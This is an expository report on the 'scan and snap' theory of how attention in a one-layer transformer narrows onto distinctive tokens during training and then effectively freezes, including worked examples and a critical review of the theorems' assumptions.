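# Scan-and-snap dynamics: how attention narrows onto distinctive tokens during training

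## The one-layer model and the two kinds of token

Scan and snap is a mathematical account of how the attention layer of a small transformer changes during training. Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models, and attention sets how much each earlier word counts towards predicting the next one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) derived the account for a single-layer transformer in *Scan and Snap* and named it after the two stages they found. During scanning, attention starts out spread over the whole text, then shifts from words that occur with many different next words to frequent words that occur with only one. During snapping, attention shifts so slowly that the pattern looks frozen.

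A single layer is far from a working language model. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a tutorial on the mathematics of transformers, describes a minimal network with one block and notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has twelve. Tian and colleagues simplify the single block further, which lets them work through its training mathematically from the first step. Several later analyses start from a similar model and change one part at a time.

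### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to one. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one token's score doubles its probability relative to every other token's.

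Training usually measures how wrong a prediction was with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero for a probability of one, 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Gradient descent reduces the loss by computing how it would respond to a small change in each adjustable number in the model, then moving each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does this with one example or a small batch at a time. When the steps are small, one can treat training as continuous motion and ask how fast each number is growing or shrinking at a given moment. Tian and colleagues do most of their mathematics this way.

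With softmax and cross-entropy, training pushes the score of the true next token up in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, and pushes the score of every other token down in proportion to its own predicted probability. These pushes shrink toward zero as the predictions become correct.

### One attention layer and one output layer

The last token of the input is the query token, written *m*. The tokens before it are the contextual tokens, and *l* stands for any one of them. The model predicts the next token, *n*. If the input is "cat sat on the" and the next token is "mat", the query token is "the" and the contextual tokens are "cat", "sat" and "on".

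The model has an attention logit $z_{ml}$ for each pair of a query token and a contextual token. A softmax over the contextual tokens turns the logits into weights that add up to one, and the model mixes the tokens by these weights. A second softmax at the output produces the prediction. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a study of a newer training algorithm, still uses a similar one-layer model with an inner softmax for attention and an outer one for prediction.

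In Tian and colleagues' 2023 model, the query token does not attend to itself. The model also lacks a standard transformer's residual connection, which adds the query token's own representation to the attended mixture so that the output layer receives both. The query token therefore affects the prediction only by determining which set of attention logits applies.

Before the mixture reaches the output layer, the model divides it by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is L2 normalisation, and it ensures that the output layer receives a vector of length one. Meta's LLaMA models use a similar method. Tian and colleagues simplify slightly by normalising the list of token weights itself, whereas real models normalise the mixture after converting tokens into embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for tokens). The two methods agree if different tokens have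 nearly orthogonal embeddings, meaning that the embeddings barely overlap. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the first paper, reports that this property holds in several trained models, including Pythia and LLaMA, so the simplification seems minor.

The output layer comes last and has a score $y_{ln}$ for every pair of a contextual token and a possible next token. To score a candidate such as "mat", it multiplies each contextual token's score for "mat" by that token's normalised weight, then adds the results. The 2023 paper calls this layer the decoder, and some later work calls it the output-value circuit. The model has no MLP, the block of nonlinear units that follows attention in a standard transformer. *JoMA* adds the MLP back.

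### Two tables of scores

A working transformer does not keep a separate score for every pair of tokens. It keeps an embedding of *d* numbers for each token, in a matrix *U*, together with weight matrices for queries, keys and values, and it computes the pair scores by multiplying these together:

$$Z = \frac{U W_Q W_K^{\top} U^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Y = U W_V^{\top} U^{\top}.$$

*Z* is the table of attention logits and *Y* is the table of output scores. Tian and colleagues skip the matrices on the right and apply gradient descent directly to *Z* and *Y*, treating every entry as a free parameter. This would be impractical for a large model because each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so each table would have about 2.5 billion entries.

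For the mathematics, though, the free tables are much easier to handle. A training example changes only the row of *Z* that belongs to its own query token, so one can study the row for "the" and ignore all the others. If the tables start at zero, the logits in each row of *Z* keep adding up to zero throughout training, which means that no contextual token's logit can rise unless another's falls. The update of the output table is also short enough to read:

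$$\dot{Y} = \eta_Y \, f \, (e_n - \alpha)^{\top}.$$

The dot stands for the rate of change, $\eta_Y$ is the output layer's learning rate, *f* is the normalised mixture, $e_n$ has a one at the true next token and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ holds the predicted probabilities. When the true next token is "mat", training raises each attended token's score for "mat" in proportion to the attention that token received, and lowers its scores for the other candidates.

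Another advantage of free tables is that each layer learns at its one set learning rate, whereas the speed at which a product of matrices changes depends on the current size of its factors. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) later analysed this in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* and found that splitting the tables into factors implicitly rescales the two learning rates. Tian and colleagues had left open how to set the two rates in the ordinary parameterisation.

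In a real transformer, changing one token's embedding shifts that token's scores with every other token at once. The tables cannot reproduce this because their entries change independently. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a one-layer model with an embedding matrix and separate query and key matrices. In that model, attention narrows and then dilutes again.

### Sequence classes, distinct tokens and common tokens

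What attention learns depends on the data, so the analysis also needs a model of the data. Tian and colleagues treat text as a mixture of sequence classes. Each class contains all the sequences that share a next token *n*, and has its own frequencies P(*l*|*n*), the probability that a contextual token is *l* given that next token. To produce a sequence, one picks the next token and its query token, then draws the contextual tokens at random from these frequencies. This reverses the order of ordinary writing, where the context comes first. The next token acts as a class label for which the contextual tokens are evidence.

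In one class, sequences such as "cat sat on the" lead to "mat". In another, sequences such as "dog sat on the" lead to "rug". Sequences in both classes end in the query token "the" and contain "sat" and "on", so only "cat" and "dog" help in choosing between "mat" and "rug".

Tian and colleagues call a contextual token distinct if it occurs with exactly one next token, and common if it occurs with two or more. Here "cat" and "dog" are distinct tokens, and "sat" and "on" are common tokens.

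Whether a token is distinct or common depends on how many answers it goes with, not on how often it appears. If every other word before "mat" were "cat", and "cat" never appeared before another answer, it would be distinct even though it was the most frequent contextual token in its class. A word that appeared only twice, once before "mat" and once before "rug", would be common. Frequency does matter later, when distinct tokens compete with each other.

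The definition is also very strict. A word that occurs a thousand times before "mat" and once before "rug" is a common token, just like "on", even though it is good evidence for "mat". This strictness also makes the label depend on the size of the training set. Tian and colleagues point out that a token may seem distinct in a small dataset but turn out to be common in a larger one. In *JoMA*, they replaced the two categories with a graded quantity, the product of a token's frequency and its average association with the correct answer. Distinct tokens have a large value, common tokens have a value near zero, and most words in real text presumably lie somewhere in between.

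The lack of a residual connection also affects the definition. Suppose that "sat" occurs before "the", where the answer is "mat", and before "his", where the answer is "chair". Under the 2023 definition, "sat" is a common token, even though the cases can already be told apart by their query tokens. In their discussion of limitations, Tian and colleagues suggest that with a residual connection, tokens would be distinct or common only relative to the classes that share a query token. They say that this makes more sense empirically, and leave the full analysis for later.

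### Attention as reweighted frequency

In a long sequence the attention layer has a simple description. Suppose that a sequence of length *T* comes from the class with next token *n*. Token *l* then appears about *T* · P(*l*|*n*) times. Every copy has the same attention logit, so every copy gets a weight proportional to exp($z_{ml}$). Adding up the copies and dividing by the total makes *T* cancel, and the attention on token *l*, over all its copies, is

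$$c_{l|n} = \frac{P(l|n)\,\exp(z_{ml})}{\sum_{l'} P(l'|n)\,\exp(z_{ml'})}.$$

Attention on a token is proportional to its frequency multiplied by a learned factor, and training can change only that factor. At the start of training, all the logits are zero, so the factor is one for every token and attention equals frequency. In this report, "uniform attention" means that each position in the sequence gets the same weight, so a token that fills 40% of the positions gets 40% of the attention.

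The formula is exact only for infinitely long sequences, but Tian and colleagues prove a bound on the error at finite length. With 95% confidence, a token's actual share of the sequence is within about 0.12 of its expected frequency at 128 tokens, the length they use in their small experiment, and within about 0.014 at 10,000 tokens. Typical errors are smaller than the bound, but at 128 tokens the token frequencies in a single sequence can still differ noticeably from those expected for its class.

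### The assumptions

*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) describes the 2023 result as restricted by its assumptions, naming the lack of positional encoding, the long sequences and the fast output layer. Tian and colleagues consider their assumptions comparable to or weaker than those of earlier analyses. Both descriptions seem fair. Some assumptions are easier to give up than others, so it helps to know what each does in the proof.

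A positional encoding marks where each token stands in the sequence. Leaving it out reduces a sequence to its token counts, which is necessary for describing a class by a list of frequencies. Tian and colleagues defend the omission by citing experiments in which transformers without positional encoding still worked decently, but this defence is weaker than it looks. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) explains that at the last position, where they make the prediction, one-layer models without the encoding systematically fail to detect a change of order. The 2023 model has one layer, so it must make the same prediction for "dog bit man yesterday" and "man bit dog yesterday". Tian and colleagues do note that one could add a relative encoding as a fixed bonus to the attention logits.

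When sequences are very long, chance differences between those in the same class disappear. They are then alike as inputs to the attention layer, so the formula above describes any of them.

The assumption that most helps make the equations solvable is that the output layer learns much faster than attention, so the learning-rate ratio (attention's rate divided by the output layer's) is far below one. Tian and colleagues can then hold attention fixed while they solve for the output table, and substitute the solution into the equation for attention. The model already imposes some ordering of this kind, because the update of *Z* contains *Y* as a factor, so attention cannot move while *Y* is zero. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports something similar for a shallow transformer that learns a formal language, where a single attention update can be enough, but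 only if the output layer is updated first. The study of the Muon algorithm goes further than Tian and colleagues, since it trains the prediction matrix beforehand on contexts of one token, then freezes it while attention learns. However, the output layer can move first without staying far ahead throughout training, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy drop the requirement that it stay ahead and vary the ratio.

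Weak correlation between classes means that the normalised mixtures of any two classes overlap only a little. The output layer can then learn each class almost independently, which splits one hard problem into *K* easy ones, where *K* is the number of classes. Formally, the overlaps must be small, with an upper limit of 1/*K* on a matrix that collects them, but they must not vanish, because training would not shift attention if the classes had nothing in common. The lower limit is 6/√*M*, where *M* is the vocabulary size, so the two limits are compatible only if *M* is larger than 36*K*². The paper's small test, with two classes and 30 tokens, does not meet this requirement, yet attention still narrows as predicted, which suggests that the exact limits are needed for the proof rather than for the behaviour itself.

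Each next token also comes with one fixed query token. This lets Tian and colleagues label a class by its next token alone and write P(*l*|*n*) instead of P(*l*|*m*,*n*). It also means that if "mat" can follow "the", it can never follow "a" or "yoga", which is false of English. Several next tokens may share a query token, and the problem is only interesting when they do. The derivation also assumes that all classes are equally frequent in training.

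### A working example

A small example has two classes with the same query token. Both classes contain a shared token *s*, and each class *i* has two tokens of its own, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*.

| Contextual token | Frequency in class 1 | Frequency in class 2 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.4 | 0.4 | common |
| *a*₁ | 0.4 | 0 | distinct |
| *b*₁ | 0.2 | 0 | distinct |
| *a*₂ | 0 | 0.4 | distinct |
| *b*₂ | 0 | 0.2 | distinct |

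Before training all logits are zero, so attention in class 1 is 0.4 on *s*, 0.4 on *a*₁ and 0.2 on *b*₁. The length of this vector is √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.6, and after L2 normalisation the output layer receives 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Class 2 gives the same numbers with its own *a* and *b*. The two mixtures overlap only through *s*, and the overlap is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, just inside the limit of 1/2 for two classes. (To meet the lower limit as well, one has to imagine a vocabulary of at least 183 tokens, most of which never occur.)

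The output table is also zero at this point, so the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Within each class, *s* and *a* are equally frequent and receive equal attention, so any later difference between them comes from the fact that *a* occurs with only one next token.

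## Snapping: why attention slows until it looks frozen

As attention shifts from common tokens to distinct ones, it slows down because the training signal that moves it fades. The training data contain a correct next token for every sequence, but no correct value for the attention on "cat". Gradient descent can adjust an attention logit only by working out how a slightly different mixture of tokens would have changed the prediction. To do this, it passes the output layer's error back through the output table *Y*. The signal that reaches attention is therefore a product:

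$$g = Y\,(e_n - \alpha).$$

The bracketed term is the error, the gap between the true next token and the predicted probabilities. Early in training the error is large but *Y* is close to zero, so "cat" and "sat" have almost the same scores for every next token, and moving attention from one to the other barely changes the prediction. Later, "cat" has a high score for "mat", so moving attention to "cat" improves the prediction. Once the model gives "mat" a probability of 99.9%, the error is so small that moving more attention to "cat" can hardly reduce it.

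Studies of other models support both halves of this explanation. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar trained a one-layer transformer to recognise whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. When they trained both layers together, that symbol's output weight outgrew the others before its attention weight did. They also proved that a single attention update fails when it comes first, whatever the initial output weights, as long as those weights don't depend on the target symbol. Their task and squared loss differ from next-token prediction with cross-entropy, but the error still has to pass through the output weights to reach attention.

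*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, by Vashisht and Ramaswamy, examines the end of training. They held the total attention on distinct tokens fixed, trained only the output layer, and measured how much the loss would change if that attention rose by 0.005. With the output table split into two factors, the loss came close to zero even when distinct tokens had only 20% of the attention. From 40% upwards, the benefit of more attention disappeared quickly, and they conclude that attention tends to settle at around that level. They acknowledge that holding attention fixed is artificial, but the experiment shows that the benefit of narrowing attention can disappear while much of the attention is still on common tokens.

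### How the signal rises and falls

Tian and colleagues work out the size of the signal in their Theorem 1. With attention held fixed and each class learned separately, a single number describes the output layer's progress on a class: the lead *u* of the correct next token's score over the score of each other candidate. The wrong candidates all start level and all receive the same downward push, so they stay level. If the vocabulary has *M* tokens, the probability of the correct one is

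$$p = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M - 1}.$$

Each example from the class increases the lead by about $\eta_Y(1-p)$, the output layer's learning rate times the remaining error. With *K* equally frequent classes, each class comes up about once every *K* steps. Treating training as continuous and solving for the lead after *t* steps gives

$$e^u + (M-1)\,u = 1 + \frac{M\eta_Y t}{K}.$$

While the lead is small, the second term on the left dominates and *u* grows linearly with time, as $\eta_Y t/K$. Once the lead is large, the exponential dominates and *u* grows only logarithmically, roughly as $\ln(M\eta_Y t/K)$.

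The strength of the signal that reaches attention is what Tian and colleagues call the speed coefficient, γ. They write it in terms of *h* = *u*/*M*, but it is easier to read in terms of the lead:

$$\gamma = \frac{M-1}{M}\;u\,(1-p).$$

Apart from a factor close to one, this is the lead multiplied by the remaining error. Early on, the error is close to one, so γ rises in proportion to *t*. Late in training, the error is roughly $K/(\eta_Y t)$, which gives

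$$\gamma \approx \frac{K\,\ln(M\eta_Y t/K)}{\eta_Y t}.$$

This falls roughly as (ln *t*)/*t*. The main statement of Theorem 1 leaves *M* out of the logarithm, although its supporting lemma includes *M*.

For ten classes, a vocabulary of 1,000 and an output learning rate of 0.5, the exact equations give the following values.

| Step | Lead *u* | Probability of the correct token | Speed coefficient γ |
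|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.16% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 12% | 4.3 |
| 138 | 6.3 | 36% | 4.0 |
| 276 | 8.6 | 84% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 97.5% | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.7 | 99.998% | 0.00035 |

The signal that drives attention peaks at about step 113, well before the predictions are good. At that step, the model still gives the correct token a probability of only 18%. By step 1,000 the signal is about a seventeenth of its peak, and by step 1,000,000 it has fallen by a further factor of more than 700.

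The time of the change has a simple explanation. The correct token has to outweigh *M* − 1 wrong ones taken together, which requires a lead of about ln *M*. Early in training the lead grows by $\eta_Y/K$ per step, so it needs about

$$t_0' = \frac{K\ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

steps, or 138 in this example. Theorem 1 describes the rise up to this point and the decline from about twice as long, 276 steps, and leaves the stretch between them uncovered. The second boundary also has a correction term that disappears only for extremely large vocabularies. With 1,000 tokens it moves the boundary from step 276 to about step 365. "Phase transition", the name Tian and colleagues give to this change, may suggest something more abrupt than the smooth hump in the table.

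The error signal never reaches zero, because with softmax and cross-entropy, a probability of exactly one would require infinite scores. Late in training, the error is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, so halving it takes roughly twice as many steps.

### From a fading signal to a frozen pattern

A weak signal could still move attention a long way if it lasted long enough, so we have to add up its effect over time. Tian and colleagues do this in Theorem 4 for a simplified case where all classes have the same query token and share a single common token. The attention logit of that common token, *z*, starts at zero and falls during scanning.

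L2 normalisation has an important effect here. Because the mixture always has length one, the only pushes on attention come from the overlap between a class and the other classes. Here the classes overlap only through the common token. As its weight shrinks, the overlap between any two classes shrinks too, approximately as

$$\frac{e^{2z}}{\rho_0^2},$$

where $1/\rho_0^2$ is the overlap at the start. The overlap enters the push on attention twice. It determines how strongly the output scores learned for other classes affect this one, and it also determines how much of that effect a shift in attention can remove. The push is therefore proportional to $e^{4z}$. Tian and colleagues arrive at

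$$\dot z = -\frac{\eta_Z\,\gamma\,e^{4z}}{C_0}, \qquad \xi_n = \frac{\gamma\,e^{4z}}{C_0}, \qquad C_0 = \frac{\rho_0^4}{K}.$$

Here $\eta_Z$ is the learning rate of attention and $\xi_n$ is the strength of the push towards the distinct tokens of class *n*. Adding up this push over time gives

$$B_n(t) = \eta_Z\int_0^t \xi_n(t')\,dt'.$$

$B_n$ limits how far attention can narrow. Training multiplies the initial advantage of a class's most frequent distinct token over its other distinct tokens by a growth factor, which is at most $e^{2B_n}$.

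One can solve the equation for *z* exactly. Multiplying both sides by $e^{-4z}$ and integrating gives

$$e^{-4z} = 1 + \frac{4\Gamma}{C_0}, \qquad \Gamma = \eta_Z\int_0^t\gamma\,dt'.$$

The accumulated signal Γ has a short form as well. The term that makes γ small late in training also makes the lead grow slowly, and the two cancel when one integrates over the lead instead of over time:

$$\Gamma = \frac{K\eta_Z}{2\eta_Y}\left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right)^2 u^2.$$

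Substituting this into the definition of $B_n$ gives

$$B_n(t) = \frac14\ln\!\left(1+\frac{4\Gamma}{C_0}\right).$$

With a large vocabulary, the two regimes are

$$B_n(t) \approx \begin{cases}\dfrac14\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{2\eta_Y\eta_Z}{K C_0}\,t^2\right) & \text{early,}\\[3mm] \dfrac14\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{2K\eta_Z}{C_0\,\eta_Y}\,\ln^2\dfrac{M\eta_Y t}{K}\right) & \text{late.}\end{cases}$$

The formula printed in the paper has $C_0 + 4\Gamma$ inside the logarithm where it should apparently have $1 + 4\Gamma/C_0$. $B_n$ is an integral that starts at time zero, so it must be zero there, but the printed formula starts at ¼ ln $C_0$ because it omits the constant −¼ ln $C_0$. This constant cancels in the difference between two values of $B_n$ from the same run, so differences are the safe quantity to compute.

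Once the terms that grow with time are much larger than one, $e^{2B_n}$ grows in proportion to *t* in the early regime and to ln *t* in the late regime. Suppose both learning rates are 0.5, with ten classes and 1,000 tokens as before, and $C_0$ is small. Going from step 10 to step 100 then multiplies the upper bound on the growth factor by about 10, while going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 multiplies it by only about 1.6, the ratio of ln 50,000,000 to ln 50,000.

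### A slowdown without a stopping point

The abstract of the 2023 paper says that narrowing does not lead to winner-takes-all, where one token receives all the attention. In the abstract they submitted for review, Tian and colleagues wrote that the process "stops". A later version says it "decelerates", which fits Theorem 4 much better.

By the theorem's formula, $B_n$ grows without limit, and so does $e^{2f^2B_n}$, a lower bound on the growth factor, where *f* is the dominant token's normalised weight at the start. The most frequent distinct token therefore eventually takes all the attention, unless another distinct token is exactly as frequent. Tian and colleagues note that winner-takes-all would follow if the push $\xi_n$ faded no faster than 1/*t*. In the late regime it fades slightly faster, as 1/(*t* ln *t*), but the sum still diverges, though extremely slowly.

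It diverges so slowly that the limit doesn't matter in practice. In the example above, the upper bound on the growth factor takes until step 50,000,000 to double from its value at step 1,000, and until about step 2 × 10⁴⁵ to increase tenfold. No training run will last that long, so the model effectively keeps the pattern it has at the end of scanning, provided that nothing else in the model disturbs it.

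The normalisation step contributes a lot to this extreme slowness. Vashisht and Ramaswamy analyse a one-layer model without it, and their equations contain the same rise and fall of the signal. In their model, the attention score that separates distinct from common tokens grows as ln² *t*, as long as common tokens keep a fixed minimum share of the attention. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, ln² *t* quadruples. Tian and colleagues' accumulated signal Γ also grows as ln² *t* late in training, but in their model any attention the common token loses reduces the overlap and weakens the next push. This turns ln² *t* into ln ln *t*, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 over the same period.

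Attention can therefore slow down either because the predictions become correct or because the common tokens run out of attention to lose. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations imply that the second reason eventually applies in their model too. Once distinct tokens hold nearly all the attention, the rate of change includes a factor that shrinks exponentially as the attention score grows, and growth slows to the pace of ln ln *t*. But their model treats all the distinct tokens of a class alike, so it cannot show whether one of them would end up with most of the attention.

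### Which steps are proved

Tian and colleagues prove Theorem 1 for a slightly altered training process. They modify the gradient of the output table to separate the classes completely, and argue that the change is small when the classes overlap weakly. For the unmodified gradient, they analyse only the case where every pair of classes overlaps equally, and find the same behaviour with a lower effective learning rate. They also prove that replacing discrete steps with continuous time changes the lead by at most twice the learning rate.

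The theorem requires many more than *K*² steps, so that each class has come up about equally often. With ten classes, that is many more than 100 steps, but in the example the signal has already peaked by step 113. At step 10, the average class has appeared once and some have not appeared. A lower output learning rate would slow the rise, so more of it would fall within the theorem's range. The example also breaks the assumption that the output layer learns much faster than attention, and the weak-overlap condition, which for ten classes requires a vocabulary of more than 3,600. The numbers therefore illustrate the shape of the formulas and are not forecasts for a real training run.

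Theorem 4 is conditional because it integrates an equation for *z* that Tian and colleagues call a qualitative estimate. The integration is exact apart from the dropped constant, but the estimate assumes a single common token, a shared query token, and a constant length for the mixture before normalisation. This length changes as attention moves, since it depends on the attention weights. The theorem therefore makes a slowdown plausible for models of this type but does not prove its rate, even for the one-layer model with free tables.

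The estimate also seems to omit a factor of *K*. The logits in a row of the attention table add up to zero, so the distinct tokens of all *K* classes together gain what the common token loses. In the equations above, the distinct tokens of each class gain that full amount. The general formula in Tian and colleagues' proof that a common token loses attention includes the missing sum over classes. Restoring it divides the exponent of the growth factor by about *K*. With ten classes, the upper bound then grows by a factor of about 1.26 instead of 10 between steps 10 and 100, and by about 1.05 instead of 1.6 between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. Attention still slows down, but scanning is much weaker when many classes share one query token and one common token.

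The fast early scan also depends on the initial overlap between classes, though the late slowdown hardly does. The factor of 10 assumed a small $C_0$, which requires classes that overlap substantially at the start. With ten classes, an overlap of 4/9, as in the two-class working example, would make $C_0$ about 0.5, which is small enough. An overlap of 0.01, closer to what the proof of Theorem 1 assumes, would make it 1,000. Even without restoring the factor of *K*, the bound would then grow by only about 1.2 between steps 10 and 100, and by about 1.5 between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000.

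### Attention maps from WikiText2

Tian and colleagues also looked for the freeze on real text. They trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using SGD with a learning rate of 5. These transformers had ordinary embeddings and weight matrices in place of the two free tables. In both models, attention in the lowest layer narrowed to fewer tokens and then froze during training.

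The learning rate stayed constant throughout. This matters because many training runs reduce the learning rate over time, which alone would make any part of a model appear to settle. The result in the three-layer model is also encouraging, since the derivation covers only one layer.

The evidence from these runs is a set of attention maps, which show the attention weights during training. The maps can show that a pattern narrows and then seems to stop changing, but they are too coarse to distinguish growth at the pace of ln ln *t* from a complete stop. They also do not show whether a fading signal is the cause. Measuring the prediction error and the gradient reaching the attention logits, at the same steps as the maps, would give better evidence for that explanation. The paper's plots of the growth factor over time, with ten classes and 1,000 tokens, do not provide this evidence because they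 come from simulating the formula, not from training a transformer.

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues plot the average attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, on validation text for one-layer models trained on WikiText2 and the larger WikiText103. For a synthetic dataset, their recall plots count how many distinct tokens keep attention weights above various thresholds. Both sets of plots compare models trained with different learning rates, so they show how sharp attention becomes but give little evidence about when it slows down.

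## How relative learning speed sets the final sharpness

A one-layer model can make "mat" more probable after "cat sat on the" in two ways. Attention can shift towards "cat", or the output layer can raise the score that "cat" gives to "mat". In a model that does not normalise the mixture, the lead of "mat" over the other candidates in the final scores is roughly the share of attention on "cat" multiplied by the lead that "cat" alone gives it. With five candidates, a probability of 99.9% requires a product of about 8.3. The model can reach this with full attention on "cat" and a score lead of 8.3 from "cat", or with a tenth of the attention and a score lead of 83.

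The loss is the same in both cases, so we cannot infer how sharp attention is from a low loss. Sharpness depends on how far each layer has moved by the time the predictions become good, because little of the error that drives both layers remains after that. The layer that learns faster contributes more to the improvement. The learning-rate ratio, attention's rate divided by the output layer's, therefore affects both the final attention pattern and the time it takes to reach it.

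### Tests with a faster output layer

Tian and colleagues tested this on two synthetic datasets. Syn-Small, the two-class test, has ten common tokens and ten distinct tokens for each class, 30 in total, and some distinct tokens are more frequent than others. Both tables started at zero, and training used SGD with momentum until the model converged. When both layers had a learning rate of 1, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens of each class. When the output layer's rate was raised to 10, giving an attention-to-output ratio of 0.1, the model converged sooner but attention stayed spread over more tokens.

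Tian and colleagues measured the entropy of attention over the distinct tokens on Syn-Medium, which has more classes, and averaged it over ten random seeds. A higher learning rate for attention lowered the entropy. A higher rate for the output layer raised it, but only once that rate was more than about twice attention's (an attention-to-output ratio below about 0.5; the paper gives the inverse). They attribute the threshold to their assumption that the output layer learns faster than attention. The equal-rate run on Syn-Small also breaks this assumption, so their theory can't explain how sharp attention became in that run.

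Where the assumption holds, the theory does predict the direction of the effect. For a large vocabulary, the accumulated signal Γ comes to

$$\Gamma \approx \frac{K}{2}\,r\,u^2, \qquad r = \frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y},$$

where *r* is the learning-rate ratio. The correct token's lead *u* determines the loss. At any given loss, a faster output layer therefore leaves attention with a smaller accumulated signal, besides bringing forward the transition from scanning to snapping.

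This formula depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates, so multiplying both by the same factor speeds up training but leaves the attention at a given loss unchanged. This makes the WikiText entropy plots hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues used a single learning rate for both layers and trained the models until convergence. If the models reached the same loss, their entropy should be the same under the formula. Entropy instead fell as the learning rate rose, which Tian and colleagues count as support for the theory.

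The theory also does not cover the result with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients. On Syn-Small with equal learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, attention settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens. Tian and colleagues leave the analysis of Adam to future work.

### A theory that does not assume a fast output layer

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* lets the ratio take any value. Vashisht and Ramaswamy simplify the data instead to keep the mathematics solvable. Each of *K* classes has *b* distinct tokens, all equally frequent. Tokens from different classes have orthogonal embeddings, so training on one class does not change the scores of another class's tokens. Common tokens are orthogonal to all the distinct tokens and average to zero, so they serve only as background. Every sequence has $N_d$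 positions for distinct tokens and $N_c$ for common tokens.

Their proof also takes the query token from the class's own tokens, so different classes have different queries. The query alone could identify the answer, but the theorem's formula for attention leaves out the query's own position, so the query can help only by directing attention. In Tian and colleagues' Theorem 4, by contrast, all classes share one query token.

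With both layers starting at zero, the symmetry of the data keeps each weight matrix moving in a fixed direction, and only its size changes. Two numbers then describe the whole model. The output scale *v* measures how strongly distinct tokens favour their own class, and the attention scale *q* is the advantage of distinct tokens over common ones in attention logits. The share of attention on distinct tokens, *a*, and the probability of the correct answer, *p*, follow from them:

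$$a = \frac{N_d\,e^q}{N_d\,e^q + N_c}, \qquad p = \frac{e^{av}}{e^{av}+K-1}.$$

Written in terms of the remaining error 1 − *p*, the two equations of their Theorem 1 are

$$\dot v = \frac{\eta_Y}{b(K-1)}\;a\,(1-p), \qquad \dot q = \frac{\eta_Z}{K b^2}\;a\,(1-a)\,v\,(1-p).$$

As in Tian and colleagues' model, the push on attention is proportional to both the remaining error and the output layer's progress, *v*. Both layers also learn faster when distinct tokens receive more attention. The factor 1 − *a* appears because attention can shift to distinct tokens only while common tokens still receive some.

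The paper's Lemma 3 shows that the output scale grows as ln *t* and the attention scale as *r* ln² *t*, as long as common tokens keep some fixed minimum share of the attention. These rates hold up to constant factors, which the proof bounds only loosely. In the simulation described below, where distinct tokens start with one eleventh of the attention, the proof's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at least 11 for the output scale and more than 100 for the attention scale. The lemma therefore establishes the pace of growth but gives only a rough idea of how sharp attention will be at a particular step.

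### Why attention grows with the square of the output scale

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the error:

$$\frac{dq}{dv} = r\,\frac{K-1}{Kb}\,(1-a)\,v.$$

Each small increase in the output scale comes with an increase in the attention scale that is proportional to the output scale reached so far. If *a* stays roughly constant, adding up these increases gives

$$q \approx r\,\frac{(K-1)(1-a)}{2Kb}\,v^2.$$

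The distance an object falls grows as the square of time because its speed keeps rising, and the square here has the same origin. Vashisht and Ramaswamy use this division to prove the lemma. Since *v* grows as ln *t*, *q* grows as *r* ln² *t*.

One can also solve the equation without holding *a* constant, because *a* depends only on *q*:

$$\frac{N_d}{N_c}\left(e^q-1\right) + q = r\,\frac{K-1}{2Kb}\,v^2.$$

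Early in training, when common tokens hold most of the attention, the *q* on the left dominates and the attention scale grows as *r*·*v*². Once distinct tokens hold most of the attention, the exponential dominates, and instead the ratio of distinct to common attention, *a*/(1 − *a*), grows as *r*·*v*².

Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated five classes with 50 distinct tokens each, using sequences with five distinct and 50 common positions. The loss went to zero at every ratio they tried. By then, attention was still close to uniform at a ratio of 0.01, while at a ratio of 100 almost all of it went to distinct tokens. Solving the equations for this setup until the loss reaches 0.001 gives the following values.

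| Learning-rate ratio | Attention on distinct tokens | Output scale *v* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 68 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 38 |
| 1 | 44% | 19 |
| 10 | 82% | 10 |
| 100 | 98% | 8.5 |

Distinct tokens start with 9% of the attention. In every row, the attention share times the output scale is about 8.3, the lead this loss requires with five candidates. From the first row to the last, the attention share rises about eightfold and the output scale falls by about the same factor.

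More training would do little to sharpen the slow layer's attention. By the same equations, a model with a ratio of 0.01 would give half its attention to distinct tokens only once the loss fell to about 10⁻⁴³. In principle, attention sharpens fully at any ratio, but in practice the ratio determines how sharp it gets.

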